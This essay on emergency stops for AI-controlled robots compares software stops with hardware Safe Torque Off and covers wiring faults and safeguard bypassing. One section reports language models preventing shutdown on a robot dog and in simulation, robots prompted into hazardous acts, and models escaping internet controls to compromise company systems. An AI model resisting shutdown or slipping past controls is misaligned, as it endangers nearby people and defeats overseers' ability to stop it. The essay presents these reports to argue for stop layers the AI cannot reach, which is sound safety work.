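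A stop has to latch so that a later command can't overwrite it. Once latched, the controller rejects all movement commands until someone resets the stop. The RBQ's push button works this way. To recover, an operator must turn the button back to its normal position and then restore the robot's posture.

Unitree resolves the conflict on the G1 with debug mode, which shuts down the built-in motion program. That program also carries out Damp(), the software command for damping mode, and Unitree notes that this service becomes invalid in debug mode. A developer who relies on Damp() as an emergency stop therefore loses it in the mode Unitree recommends for testing new control software, although L2 and B on the remote control still work. A team that tested Damp() only in normal mode could first discover during an emergency that it doesn't work in debug mode.

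### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware protection is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked unsafe operation. AECL relied more on software for these tasks in the Therac-25 and did not include all of the Therac-20's hardware protection.

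The Therac-20 and Therac-25 contained the same software error. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, the software could miss the change and leave the machine set up partly for one type of treatment and partly for another. Interlocks on the Therac-20 limited the consequences, but on the Therac-25 the error contributed to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner count six known Therac-25 accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, involving massive overdoses that caused deaths and serious injuries.

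The accidents continued after repairs. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985. A patient there received an overdose that December, and Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after later accidents.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the software alone, because organisational and managerial failures also contributed. Still, the comparison with the Therac-20 is unusually direct evidence for hardware interlocks, because the same error had far worse results on the Therac-25, which lacked them.

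A hardware backup can still depend on software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. The RBQ's red button could be an example, because Rainbow Robotics' emergency procedures do not specify whether its signal passes through the robot's ordinary software.

### A dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026, a humanoid robot dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked tableware off a table. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which an employee struggles to pull the robot away and two more come to help. The robot kept marching in place while they held it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the first employee held it from behind while trying to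 open its control app, and that all three repeatedly ducked to avoid its arms. Staff eventually deactivated the robot.

Nobody was injured, and the cause was probably an ordinary mistake. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), citing the Mercury News, reports that employees said someone had selected a high-energy dance by accident. The company said the robot was not malfunctioning but was closer to diners than usual, according to Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. By these accounts, the robot carried out the command it received, and the staff still could not stop it quickly.

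It is unclear what stop controls the robot had. Bug.hr's Croatian report, *Pretjerano rasplesanog humanoida jedva obuzdalo osoblje restorana u kojem je zabavljao goste*, says it was presumably an AgiBot X2, but no confirmation has appeared. The Daily Beast mentions staff fumbling with a remote control, while other reports mention a phone app. The reports do not establish whether the robot had an emergency stop on its body or whether the staff knew how to use one.

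If the robot was an X2, the emergency stop on its remote would have made every joint lose force, and the robot would have collapsed. But KTVU reports that it froze in the middle of a dance move, so the staff may have used a different control.

### What software stops do better

Removing all torque would have ended the dance quickly, but it could also have dropped the X2, which weighs about 35 kilograms, beside a table of diners. Boston Dynamics warns that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly, and encourages developers to use SETTLE_THEN_CUT or a separate safe power-off command, which sits the robot down first.

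A software stop can use the motors to end a movement safely. A controller can brake a swinging arm, lower a box onto a table or move a foot to regain balance. On stairs, it can keep the robot standing until someone arrives. If power is cut instead, Rainbow Robotics warns that the RBQ's legs do not lock and that the robot may slide or roll. Controlled stops still take space, and the company advises people to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre for safety-related stops on flat ground.

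A robot can also resume work more easily after a software stop. Lenovo's *High-Level Motion Service Interfaces* lists both "Software Emergency Stop" and "Resume from Emergency Stop" among the commands for its Daystar robot, while the Go1 needs a full restart after its emergency stop cuts motor power. Easy recovery helps when a robot stops many times a day for people crossing its path, but a faulty program could send the resume command too early.

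People are also less reluctant to use a gentle stop. AgiBot tells users to activate the X2's emergency stop only in an emergency, because the robot will collapse. An operator who is unsure whether a movement is dangerous may therefore hesitate to press that button, but has little to lose by telling the robot to stand still.

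## What does a hardware gate guarantee that a software stop cannot?

A software stop can end a movement more gently than STO, but only while the software works. STO guarantees, whether or not the software works, that no program can make the motor produce sustained driving torque while the STO input is off.

This guarantee holds only while the input is in the range specified as "off", which doesn't include every voltage below 24 volts. Control Techniques promises SIL 3 only while the input stays below 5 volts and 0.5 milliamps. Texas Instruments' circuit treats less than 10 volts as off and more than 15 volts as on, and the design relies on the voltage never settling in between. The guarantee also starts only after the drive has responded, which can take 20 milliseconds or more.

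A hardware gate guarantees that no program can make the motor produce sustained driving torque. The motor may still jerk briefly if two transistors fail together. A spinning permanent-magnet motor may also brake itself as current flows through the diodes beside the transistors, but this current cannot propel it. Gravity, springs and people can still move the joint, because the guarantee covers only programs.

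### The argument in four steps

1. The motor produces sustained torque only if the transistors switch in the right sequence.
2. The transistors switch only if their gate drivers have power.
3. The gate drivers have power only while the STO signal is on.
4. If the signal disappears for any reason, the motor loses torque.

A brushless motor needs a rotating magnetic field to keep turning, and an inverter with stuck transistors cannot produce one. Three-phase mains power produces a rotating field by itself, so a motor connected directly to the mains can be stopped only by opening a contactor, and it will keep running if the contacts weld together.

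The first step fails for brushed motors, because two shorted transistors could connect such a motor to the battery and run it continuously, even with STO active. A robot maker who uses small brushed motors in a gripper therefore needs a separate safety argument for them.

Cutting the gate drivers' supply works only if no power reaches them another way. The pulses themselves can carry power, so Texas Instruments added transistors to block it. Electrical interference is another possible source. Control Techniques tested its STO function with electrostatic discharges of up to 15,000 volts, strong radio fields and bursts of 4,000 volts. The company writes that the discharges and bursts might destroy the drive but will not switch it on while STO is active.

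Sources disagree on whether one STO input is enough for SIL 3 and PL e. Collins (2018), in *How do STO inputs affect SIL3/PLe conformity for AC drives?*, writes that both grades require two inputs on separate channels. Control Techniques claims both grades for its single-input version, but it also advises protecting the outside wiring or adding a second way to cut the power, which brings the two positions closer.

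In the last step, the motor can produce torque only while the STO signal keeps arriving, whereas a stop message has to arrive to have any effect. If someone cuts the cable or the safety controller loses power, the motor loses torque. Control Techniques does not let users reverse the input so that 24 volts would mean "stop". The return side of the circuit connects to ground, so a damaged signal wire that touches grounded metal also stops the motor. A heartbeat also triggers a stop when its messages cease, but a program usually has to detect that they have ceased and then act.

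The argument doesn't mention what the commands contain, so it remains valid when a developer installs a new policy.

### Which faults defeat which stop

The table compares a software stop with STO and with the logic-chip enable found in many ordinary drives. It assumes that a separate safety controller sends the signals for the logic chip and STO by wire.

| Fault | Software stop | Logic-chip enable | STO |
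|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Works if the command goes to the motion controller or drive, fails if it goes to the policy | Works | Works |
| Crashed operating system on the robot's computer | Fails unless a separate controller reacts to the silence | Works | Works |
| Lost network | Fails unless commands expire or a watchdog acts | Works | Works |
| Policy still commanding motion | Works reliably only if the stop latches | Works | Works |
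| Intruder on the robot's computer | Unreliable, because the intruder may block or cancel it | Works | Works |
| Corrupted drive firmware | Unreliable, because the firmware may have to carry it out | Works if the firmware cannot override the chip | Works |
| Shorted transistor | No sustained torque, with or without a stop | No sustained torque, with or without a stop | No sustained torque, with or without a stop |
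| One part of the hardware gate stuck on | Works if the programs do | Fails, often without anyone noticing beforehand | Works, because the fault itself removes torque or another channel does |

The logic chip protects as well as STO against every fault in the policy and the robot's computer. STO does better in the last row, where the gate itself has a fault. So a robot with an ordinary hardware enable on its own wire is much better protected against its AI than one with only a stop button in an app, even though neither has STO.

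### Designs that void the guarantee

The guarantee applies only while the STO input is off, and three design choices can let the AI's computer turn the input back on.

**The AI's computer drives the STO line.** A designer might connect the STO input to one of this computer's outputs to save the cost of a safety controller. The STO circuit would still work, but a frozen program could leave 24 volts on the line indefinitely.

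The AI's computer can safely take part if it can only remove the signal. For example, the safety controller and the computer can each have a switch, wired in series, so that the motor has torque only while both are closed. Texas Instruments treats its monitoring microcontroller this way and assumes a rating of only SIL 1 for it, although the complete circuit is meant for SIL 3.

If a program can reset the latch over a network, the stop lasts only until the program sends a reset. In Ding and colleagues' work cell, an operator has to clear the light curtain or release the emergency stop button, and then acknowledge the stop on an operator panel. A reset button in an app would save the operator a walk, but a faulty or hostile program on the same network might be able to send the same reset message.

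**If software can configure a stop, the guarantee depends on who can change the configuration.** Computer&Automation's *current products from the safety sector* lists the FS10, a module from the motor maker Dunkermotoren that provides STO and SS1 inside the drive housing. Software can configure its inputs and outputs, yet the module meets SIL 2 and PL d, so configurable inputs do not rule out a safety rating. But if the AI's computer can change the configuration, a faulty program might disconnect the stop input from its function.

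In all three cases, the check is whether any command from the AI's computer can restore motor torque during a stop. If one can, the robot in effect has a software stop.

Reading the stop's status is less risky than controlling it, but people can still misuse the information. Control Techniques' drives report whether the STO input is on, but the company does not classify that report as safety data, so an on-screen message that STO is active is not a sufficient reason to reach into the robot.

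### Why independence matters for a learned policy

Emergency stops generally have to be independent of any complex or "intelligent" control, according to Control Techniques. The case for this rule is stronger when a learned policy controls the robot, because nobody can test such a policy exhaustively.

The policy in *SENTINEL* controls 29 joints. With only ten positions per joint, there are 10²⁹ possible postures. Testing them all at 50 per second would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ years, even without varying the robot's speed, surroundings or instructions.

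Testing a sample of situations is possible but slow. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets the SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, testers would have to run it for about 30 million hours without such a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take 3.4 years to do this, and testers would have to start again if the policy were retrained.

Tests of language models that choose a robot's tasks have found serious failures. Lindahl (2025) reports on a study that prompted robots to carry out harmful or unlawful instructions in everyday situations, such as helping an older adult at home. Every model failed, and the researchers call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes how he and his colleagues got several AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things using only text prompts.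 He argues for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", including a physical emergency brake.

A language model may also interfere with a software stop. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog prevented a software shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

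Researchers disagree about the cause of such behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes earlier results from a virtual environment to ambiguous instructions. The models had to solve a series of maths problems but also accept a shutdown that would interrupt the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of runs when the instructions merely asked for compliance, and it complied in all 1,000 runs when they gave the shutdown clear priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearer instructions.

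That explanation may not cover every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that one of these models, Grok 4, still resisted in 2% of cases when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4. But Thorstad warns against drawing strong conclusions from one study of one task, and sees most of the other twelve models' results as possible evidence against widespread resistance.

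Google DeepMind regards its findings as evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that nobody intended. A robot arm that keeps moving because of a misunderstanding can injure someone as badly as one that keeps moving for any other reason, so the cause matters little to the design of a stop. Clearer instructions can make such misunderstandings less frequent, but an STO line that the model's programs cannot access removes torque regardless of why the arm is still moving.

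### Safety controllers run software too

Many safety controllers are programmable, which seems to undermine the case for a hardware gate. An older European standard, EN 954-1, covered only simple hardware with no programmable parts. Its successor, ISO 13849-1, allows software, as does IEC 62061.

Programmable controllers can also achieve very low failure rates. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example with 2 dangerous failures per billion hours for the controller's processor, 1 for its input module and 2 for its output module. The total of 5 is one twentieth of the SIL 3 limit of 100. Control Techniques gives a lower rate for its simple STO circuit, 0.8 per billion hours, but both figures are well within the limit.

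A safety controller can therefore earn its rating even though it runs software, because it is independent of the machine's ordinary controls and its task is simple enough to assess. Suppose its program reads a light curtain, a stop button and a reset button, and stores whether a stop is active. These four yes-or-no values have only 16 combinations, so an engineer can specify and check the right response to each one. The controller's processor and operating software are more complex and need a separate assessment, but the manufacturer can do this once for many machines. An engineer cannot list every situation and the right response to it for a policy that has to handle unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar kitchen.

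Some hardware does not provide this guarantee either. A logic-chip enable can fail unnoticed, and a relay switched by the AI's computer is not independent of that computer.

In Ding and colleagues' cell, the safety controller is safety-rated, but it sends its stop message to a program on the G1's own Linux computer, which is unrated and also runs the balancing policy. The program follows an industrial programming standard, but Ding and colleagues make no SIL or PL claim for this part of the chain because the computer has no safety rating. They also exclude an obstacle stop based on lidar (laser distance sensing) from the safety case because they have not established its rating or independence.

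Adding a second copy of the same software does not solve this problem. Control Techniques points out that a designer cannot reach SIL 3 by adding channels to a drive whose STO is only SIL 2, because the channels may share design errors. Similarly, two computers running the same policy are likely to make the same mistake from the same misleading camera image.

### What network access changes

Unlike a relay, a programmable safety controller is vulnerable to someone changing its program. Its failure rate covers random hardware faults, and the development rules address programming mistakes. Neither shows how well the controller would withstand an attacker who tried to change its program over a network.

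Lenze's *safety engineering* describes a controller that processes both ordinary and safety logic, connected to a network that carries both kinds of data on the same physical line. This design simplifies installation, but it can create a path from the robot's computer to the safety controller.

Safety messages on such networks have extra protection. PROFIsafe, the protocol in Ding and colleagues' cell, numbers its messages, sets a time limit and adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the message's contents. The receiver can then detect lost, late or damaged messages. These checks are meant to catch accidental errors. Anyone who knows the method can calculate a valid checksum, so the checksum does not prove who sent a message.

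The intruder could be an AI system. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an AI company. These were research models with reduced safeguards, and no robots were involved. Still, the incident is a reason not to rely on software restrictions alone to keep an AI's computer from accessing a safety controller.

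A designer can avoid much of this risk by putting the two on separate networks and requiring physical access to the machine for any change to the safety program. If they have to share a network, the designer can wire an emergency stop button's contacts directly into the STO lines after the safety controller. Pressing the button then removes the signal even if someone has altered the controller's program.

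### What STO leaves running

STO affects only the motors whose drives receive its signal. The robot's computer can still send messages, open a networked door or start a conveyor. If one model controls twenty robots from a data centre, activating STO on one leaves the other nineteen able to move.

Stopping the AI does not necessarily cancel its earlier commands either. Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction that an AI agent has already sent to another system. Similarly, if a robot has already sent a conveyor a start command, the conveyor needs its own stop.

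Controls on the AI itself have to act elsewhere. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes possible shutdown points, including chips, data centres and network connections, and argues that different incidents require different ones. According to Gulf News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

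When an operator has to stop both a robot and its AI, the order can matter. Shutting down the computer first leaves the motor controllers to run their fallback behavior. On a robot that can safely lose torque, the operator should therefore activate STO before disconnecting the AI.

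## How can a stop request fail to reach the gate?

An STO circuit removes torque only when the 24-volt signal at its input turns off. When someone walks up to a moving robot arm, a light curtain has to detect them and switch off its outputs, the safety controller has to react, and the voltage on the wire to the drive has to fall below the drive's threshold. A fault at any of these points can leave the arm moving, even if the STO circuit works.

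### Sensors that miss a person

A light curtain allows movement only while every beam reaches its receiver, so most of its faults cause an unnecessary stop. Dirt on the lens, a dead transmitter or a post knocked out of line by a forklift can all block or cut off a beam. The dangerous faults let light reach the receiver while a person is in the way. A polished steel cabinet beside the curtain can do this by reflecting a beam around someone's hand. Installers keep shiny surfaces away from the beams and pass a test rod through the whole curtain to check that it responds everywhere.

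Even a perfect curtain has gaps between its beams, and a hand can reach some way through before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues give the formula that ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, uses to allow for this:

extra distance = 8 × (d − 14 mm)

Here d is the thickness of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick has to stand an extra 128 millimetres from the danger.

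A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area and requests a stop when something enters a protective field. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (Bauder, Bömer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the user defines this field with an external programming tool before the machine starts up. If the user draws the field half a metre too short, the scanner works as configured, but a person can get half a metre too close before it requests a stop. Because the scanned area is flat, a scanner at ankle height also misses an arm that reaches in above the beam.

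Muting deliberately and temporarily suspends a light curtain, typically to let a pallet through. Extra sensors detect the pallet and start the muting. If a person walks in close beside the pallet, or one of those sensors sticks on, the curtain gives no protection. Designers therefore require several muting sensors to respond in the right order, limit how long the muting can last, and leave too little room for a person to walk beside the pallet.

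Safety-rated sensors test themselves for faults. Light curtains usually switch their beams on one after another, so a receiver that reports light at the wrong moment reveals a fault. The curtain also briefly switches off each of its two outputs to check that the voltage disappears. If one output sticks on, the curtain switches off the other. A simple door switch has no electronics for such tests, so Bauder and colleagues assign them to the safety controller, which can compare the switch's signals and their timing. These tests can find broken parts but not a curtain in the wrong place.

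### Why a learned person detector usually has no safety rating

A camera with a neural network could recognise a person anywhere in a room, without a fixed boundary, but it requests a stop only when it detects someone. If glare blinds the camera or a cloth covers the lens, the network detects nobody and the robot keeps moving. The same happens if the image freezes while the room is empty. By contrast, a light curtain permits movement only when light reaches every receiver.

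Engineers can catch some of these faults by numbering the camera's images to detect a frozen one, and by stopping the robot when an image is too dark or too bright. The network can also miss a person in a good image because of unusual clothing, a crouching posture or a scene unlike its training data. It is much harder to establish an upper limit on how often this happens. Every component is working, so component failure rates do not help.

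Suppose a detector finds a visible person in 99.9% of images, and the camera takes 30 images a second. On average, the detector misses that person once every 33 seconds. One miss makes another more likely, because someone who is hard to recognise behind a box in one image is still behind the box a thirtieth of a second later. The detector may therefore miss them for as long as they stay there, even though three misses in a row would occur only once in a billion sets of three images if the misses were independent.

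A safety rating requires evidence about this kind of failure. Ding and colleagues left their robot's lidar stop out of the safety case because they lacked comparable evidence. An unrated detector can still make a robot safer by slowing it when someone approaches, as long as a rated sensor can request the stop without relying on that detector.

### Buttons that move but do not open the circuit

Current flows through the contacts of an emergency stop button until someone presses it. The contacts can weld together, so these buttons use direct opening, in which pressing the button forces the contacts apart through rigid parts instead of a spring.

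On many control panels, the contacts are in a separate block that clips to the back of the emergency stop button. If the block comes loose, the button still goes down and clicks, but the contacts stay closed. A second channel does not help if its contacts are in the same block. Some manufacturers therefore add a monitoring contact that opens when the block separates from the button. On other buttons, only a press test reveals the fault.

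A working button may also be out of reach, such as one on a robot's back when the person is facing its swinging arms. A robot that moves around people therefore needs a handheld stop or buttons at several places. Even then, the person has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button. If that takes 1.5 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres in that time.

Some drives also fail to cut torque if the stop request is too brief. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)*, a manual page for a drive whose STO certification was still pending, describes a delay of 450 to 550 milliseconds before the hardware removes torque, which allows time for a controlled stop. If voltage returns to the inputs during the delay, the hardware does not remove torque, although the drive's software may still stop the motor. Aerotech does not count that software stop as part of the safety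 function because the software has no safety rating. An emergency stop button that stays down until someone releases it avoids the problem, as does a safety controller that holds the request.

### Why a short can be worse than a broken wire

A broken STO wire removes torque, but a short to another wire can keep supplying the STO input with 24 volts even after the safety controller has switched off its output. In a robot arm, the STO wire may share a cable with 24-volt supply wires and bend with them at every joint, which gradually wears the insulation.

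| Wiring fault | Effect on a stop request | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken signal wire | None needed, because the motor has already lost torque | Repair the wire |
| Signal wire touching grounded metal | None needed, because the motor has already lost torque | Repair the insulation |
| Signal wire touching a 24-volt wire | This input stays on, so only another channel can stop the motor | Test pulses and a second way to stop, or protected wiring |
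| Wires of the two channels touching | Both inputs still switch off, but one further fault can hold both on | Staggered test pulses, insulation, separate tests of each channel |
| Broken ground connection at the controller | The input may stay above its "off" threshold | A dedicated return wire |
| Leakage current through an output that is off | The input may stay above its "off" threshold | An output with low enough leakage |

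Aerotech's main concern is a short between the two channels. If a stray strand of copper joins STO 1 to STO 2, both inputs still go off whenever the controller switches off both outputs, so the short can go unnoticed for years. If the controller's first output then sticks on, only the second output switches off at the next stop request. The first output keeps feeding both inputs through the strand, and the motor keeps its torque.

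Aerotech's drive compares the two channels after each stop and holds the motor off if they disagree. This catches a 24-volt short on one channel but misses a short between the channels, which keeps both inputs at the same voltage. Aerotech therefore requires testing each channel separately. If someone switches off only STO 1 and the drive still shows both inputs powered, the channels may be shorted together.

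The manual also warns that "the drive does not check for short circuits on the external STO wiring." If the safety controller does not check for them either, the machine builder has to construct the wiring so that such shorts can be ruled out.

A less obvious cause is a broken ground connection. The drive measures the voltage at its STO input relative to its own 0-volt terminal, while the safety controller switches its output off by bringing it to the controller's 0 volts. If the controller's ground connection breaks, current from its other circuits can raise its 0-volt point towards 24 volts. The "off" output rises with it, and the drive can read it as "on". Control Techniques therefore require a dedicated wire between the 0-volt terminals of the drive and the controller, so that both measure from the same point.

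Some of Control Techniques' drives will work without the dedicated 0-volt wire because their STO inputs share a 0-volt connection with the ordinary inputs. Leaving the wire out is dangerous on these drives because the installer may not notice the mistake. On drives with fully isolated STO inputs, the motor will not run until the installer connects the wire.

Leakage can matter even when the wiring is intact, because an electronic output passes a small current when it is off. The outputs of one Schmersal safety device can leak up to 0.5 milliamps, according to data reposted on manuals.online. Control Techniques' limits for an "off" signal are 5 volts and 0.5 milliamps, so that leakage leaves no margin on current. It would produce only about 1.7 volts across a typical input resistance of 3,300 ohms, so a healthy drive would stay off. The limits are stricter than a healthy drive needs because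 they must also hold when the drive has an internal fault.

Inputs differ widely in how much leakage they accept. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe digital inputs* gives 1.5 milliamps as the "off" limit for one set of inputs, three times Control Techniques' figure. An output that suits one manufacturer's equipment may therefore not suit another's, even though both use 24 volts. Older Control Techniques drives have lower limits than current ones, so replacing the safety controller on an old robot means checking the leakage again.

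### How test pulses find a short

When a safety controller measures 24 volts on a line, the voltage may come from its own output or from a short. To distinguish the two, the controller briefly switches the output off and checks that the voltage falls. If it doesn't, something else is supplying the line.

For example, suppose a controller switches off output 1 for 1 millisecond every 100 milliseconds, and does the same to output 2 with an offset of 50 milliseconds:

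| Time | Healthy wiring | Line 1 touching 24 volts | Lines 1 and 2 touching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 ms: output 1 off | Line 1 falls | Line 1 stays at 24 volts | Line 1 stays at 24 volts, fed by output 2 |
| 50 to 51 ms: output 2 off | Line 2 falls | Line 2 falls | Line 2 stays at 24 volts, fed by output 1 |

The controller finds either short within about 100 milliseconds, and a drive that ignores pulses of up to 1 millisecond keeps its motor running throughout. If the two lines are touching, the controller can still stop the motor by switching off both outputs. If line 1 is touching a 24-volt wire, only line 2 or a separate power switch can stop it.

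The pulses must be offset to reveal a short between the channels. If both outputs went off together, both lines would fall, and the short would go undetected. ZVEI's *24V Interfaces*, a 2022 recommendation from the German electrical and digital industry association, advises an offset of at least twice the pulse length. It also calls for each pulse to last no more than 1% of the interval between pulses, unless the data sheet states the ratio. The example meets both conditions.

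A drive that ignores only gaps of up to 1 millisecond may treat a 2-millisecond test pulse as a stop, and the robot will keep stopping for no visible reason. ZVEI therefore groups devices into classes by pulse length, so that a designer can match a sensor or controller to the equipment that receives its signal. In the Schmersal data, pulses last at most 0.3 milliseconds and typically occur once a second. They are well below the 1-millisecond limit, but a short circuit can go undetected for about a second between pulses.

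A button has no electronics to generate pulses, so the safety controller sends pulses through the button's contacts and checks that they come back. While the button is not pressed, the pulses appear as regular gaps in the 24 volts the controller receives. A short to a supply wire removes the gaps, and ZVEI specifies that the controller must then enter a safe state.

With two channels, the controller can also compare when they switch. If one contact of a button opens two seconds after the other, the slow one may be starting to stick. ZVEI calls the permitted delay the discrepancy time, and a longer delay counts as a fault.

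### One channel or two

A second wire helps more when something checks both wires for faults. In a manual of example emergency stop circuits, the component maker Wieland Electric rates a one-channel circuit at performance level (PL) c and a two-channel circuit at PL d. Only a two-channel circuit that detects shorts between the channels reaches PL e.

For a drive with one STO input, Control Techniques recommends either a second way to cut the power or protected wiring. The second way can be a contactor, which the controller opens if it detects 24 volts on a line that should be off. Protected wiring means that the STO wire runs separately from other wires or inside a grounded metal screen. Anything that cuts through the insulation of a screened cable is likely to connect the wire to ground, which stops the motor.

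The contactor suits a fixed machine better than a battery-powered robot, whose joint drives could briefly keep running on their capacitors. A grounded screen needs only one signal wire, but inside a moving arm the screen must withstand the same bending as the wire. For a robot whose STO lines run through its joints, two inputs with staggered test pulses are probably the best choice, because the controller can detect worn insulation on one channel while the other still works.

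### Wrong settings and automatic restart

A stop request can be lost or delayed if the safety controller's program is wrong, even when the hardware works. An engineer might add a second arm to a robot and forget to link the existing light curtain to the new arm's stop output in the program, or enter a delay of 5 seconds instead of 0.5. Test pulses don't detect these mistakes, because every wire and output works. Engineers can find them by interrupting each sensor and pressing each button in turn, checking that every joint stops as intended, and repeating the tests after any change to the program.

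Automatic restart can undo a successful stop. Suppose a worker walks through a light curtain to pick up a part, and the arm stops. Once the worker is inside the cell, the beams are clear again. If the controller restarts the arm whenever the beams are clear, the arm will move with the worker beside it. A manual reset prevents this as long as the reset button is outside the cell, out of reach from inside, and placed so that the person pressing it can see the whole area.

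On Aerotech's drive, motor power can return less than 1 millisecond after both STO inputs receive voltage again. According to the manual, the software is "typically" configured to keep power from returning automatically, so the user has to check the setting.

A careless restart is more dangerous with a learned policy, because the policy may keep sending targets during the stop. If a target is 0.5 radians from the joint's actual position, a controller with a gain of 100 newton-metres per radian will command 50 newton-metres as soon as torque returns. The motion controller should set its targets to the joints' current positions before it resumes.

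### Stop requests over networks and radio

Most safety-rated communication uses the "black channel" principle, which Bauder and colleagues describe. The network can be ordinary and unreliable because the devices at each end run checks like those of PROFIsafe.

Suppose a safety controller sends a drive a stream of numbered messages that permit movement, and message 42 is due next:

- If the network delivers message 41 again, the old number shows that the permission is out of date.
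- If interference changes part of message 42, the checksum no longer matches the contents. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching.
- If message 42 does not arrive at all, the receiver's time limit expires.

In each case the receiver stops the motor if it has no valid permission when the time runs out. In Ding and colleagues' cell, messages normally cross the wireless network in 30 to 39 milliseconds, but the receiver waits up to 192 milliseconds to avoid stopping at every small delay.

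ISO 13849-2 lists the faults that designers of safety controls have to consider. A draft revision (ISO, 2026) adds a table of transmission errors and an annex on soft errors, which change stored data without damaging the hardware.

A wireless emergency stop can also be designed to cut motor power when its signal is lost. In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a handheld stop they built for a tracked rescue robot from about €83 of materials. The handset sends its state over three kinds of radio link. Two carry about 20 messages a second, and the third, a long-range link called LoRa, carries about nine. If no message arrives over any link for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts power to its motors. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot would cover 45 centimetres in that time.

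Fabian and colleagues switched the stop state 1,000 times in each of five situations and measured the delay:

| Situation | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Clear view, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

The wall quadrupled the average delay, and the longest delay behind a pillar only 3 metres away was almost as long as the longest through the wall. A test in an open laboratory can therefore underestimate the delay of a wireless stop. Fabian and colleagues timed how long the motor power took to come back on rather than go off, since the content of a message hardly affects how fast it travels. Their figures leave out the time the motor voltage takes to decay.

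These tests support using the handset for experiments, but they are far from enough for a safety rating. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 presses show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% per press. The remote signal also passes through a microcontroller on the robot that could fail. Stop buttons on the robot's arm avoid this weakness because their wires can shut off the motor power without the microcontroller.

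*ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle for automated driving with two separate stop systems. In the first, the vehicle's modules monitor each other's messages and trigger a safe stop when a message doesn't arrive in time. The second is STO, which people can trigger with a certified wireless emergency stop or a switch on the vehicle. A fault in the message system therefore need not prevent a person from removing torque.

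### Bypassed safeguards

People also disable stop requests on purpose. They may fasten a spare magnet to a door sensor so that it reports a closed door, or wire 24 volts directly to an STO input. Aerotech's drive may even come with a small circuit board that defeats STO so the motor can always run. This is convenient on a test bench, but if someone forgets to remove the board, the robot works normally until someone requests a stop and the request has no effect.

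Bypassing safeguards is common in industry. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by Germany's accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines they knew, permanently on 10% and for certain tasks on the other 17.2%. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%.

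These are estimates rather than inspection results, and DGUV recruited participants through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in the problem. Comparisons with the past are also uncertain, because DGUV applies a 2006 study's figure of about 37% to stationary industrial machines, while KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies it to protective devices. In the newer survey, 57.3% of respondents thought that bypassing had declined over the past ten years, and 18.5% thought it had increased.

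In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with switches, compared with 14.9% for light barriers and similar devices. DGUV attributes the difference to such devices getting in the way less. For a robot cell that people enter many times a day, this favours a light curtain over a door, provided the curtain can stand far enough from the robot.

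People mostly bypass safeguards to get a job done. Respondents named troubleshooting most often (63.3%), followed by setup and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). These tasks often require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves, and Werner and colleagues note that people often can't simply disconnect the motors then. Testing a new robot policy is similar, because an engineer may want to stand near the robot, change a setting and try again. An unpredictable policy may also move the robot's own arm into the light curtain and trip it.

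Bauder and colleagues, most of whom work for companies that make safety components, write that people repeatedly blame safety technology for downtime and that this encourages tampering. They propose letting a machine run for at most a week after a fault in one of two channels, if diagnostics can show that the other still works. This could remove a reason to bypass both channels, but it leaves the machine without a spare channel until someone repairs the fault. For STO itself, they recommend an immediate shutdown after any fault.

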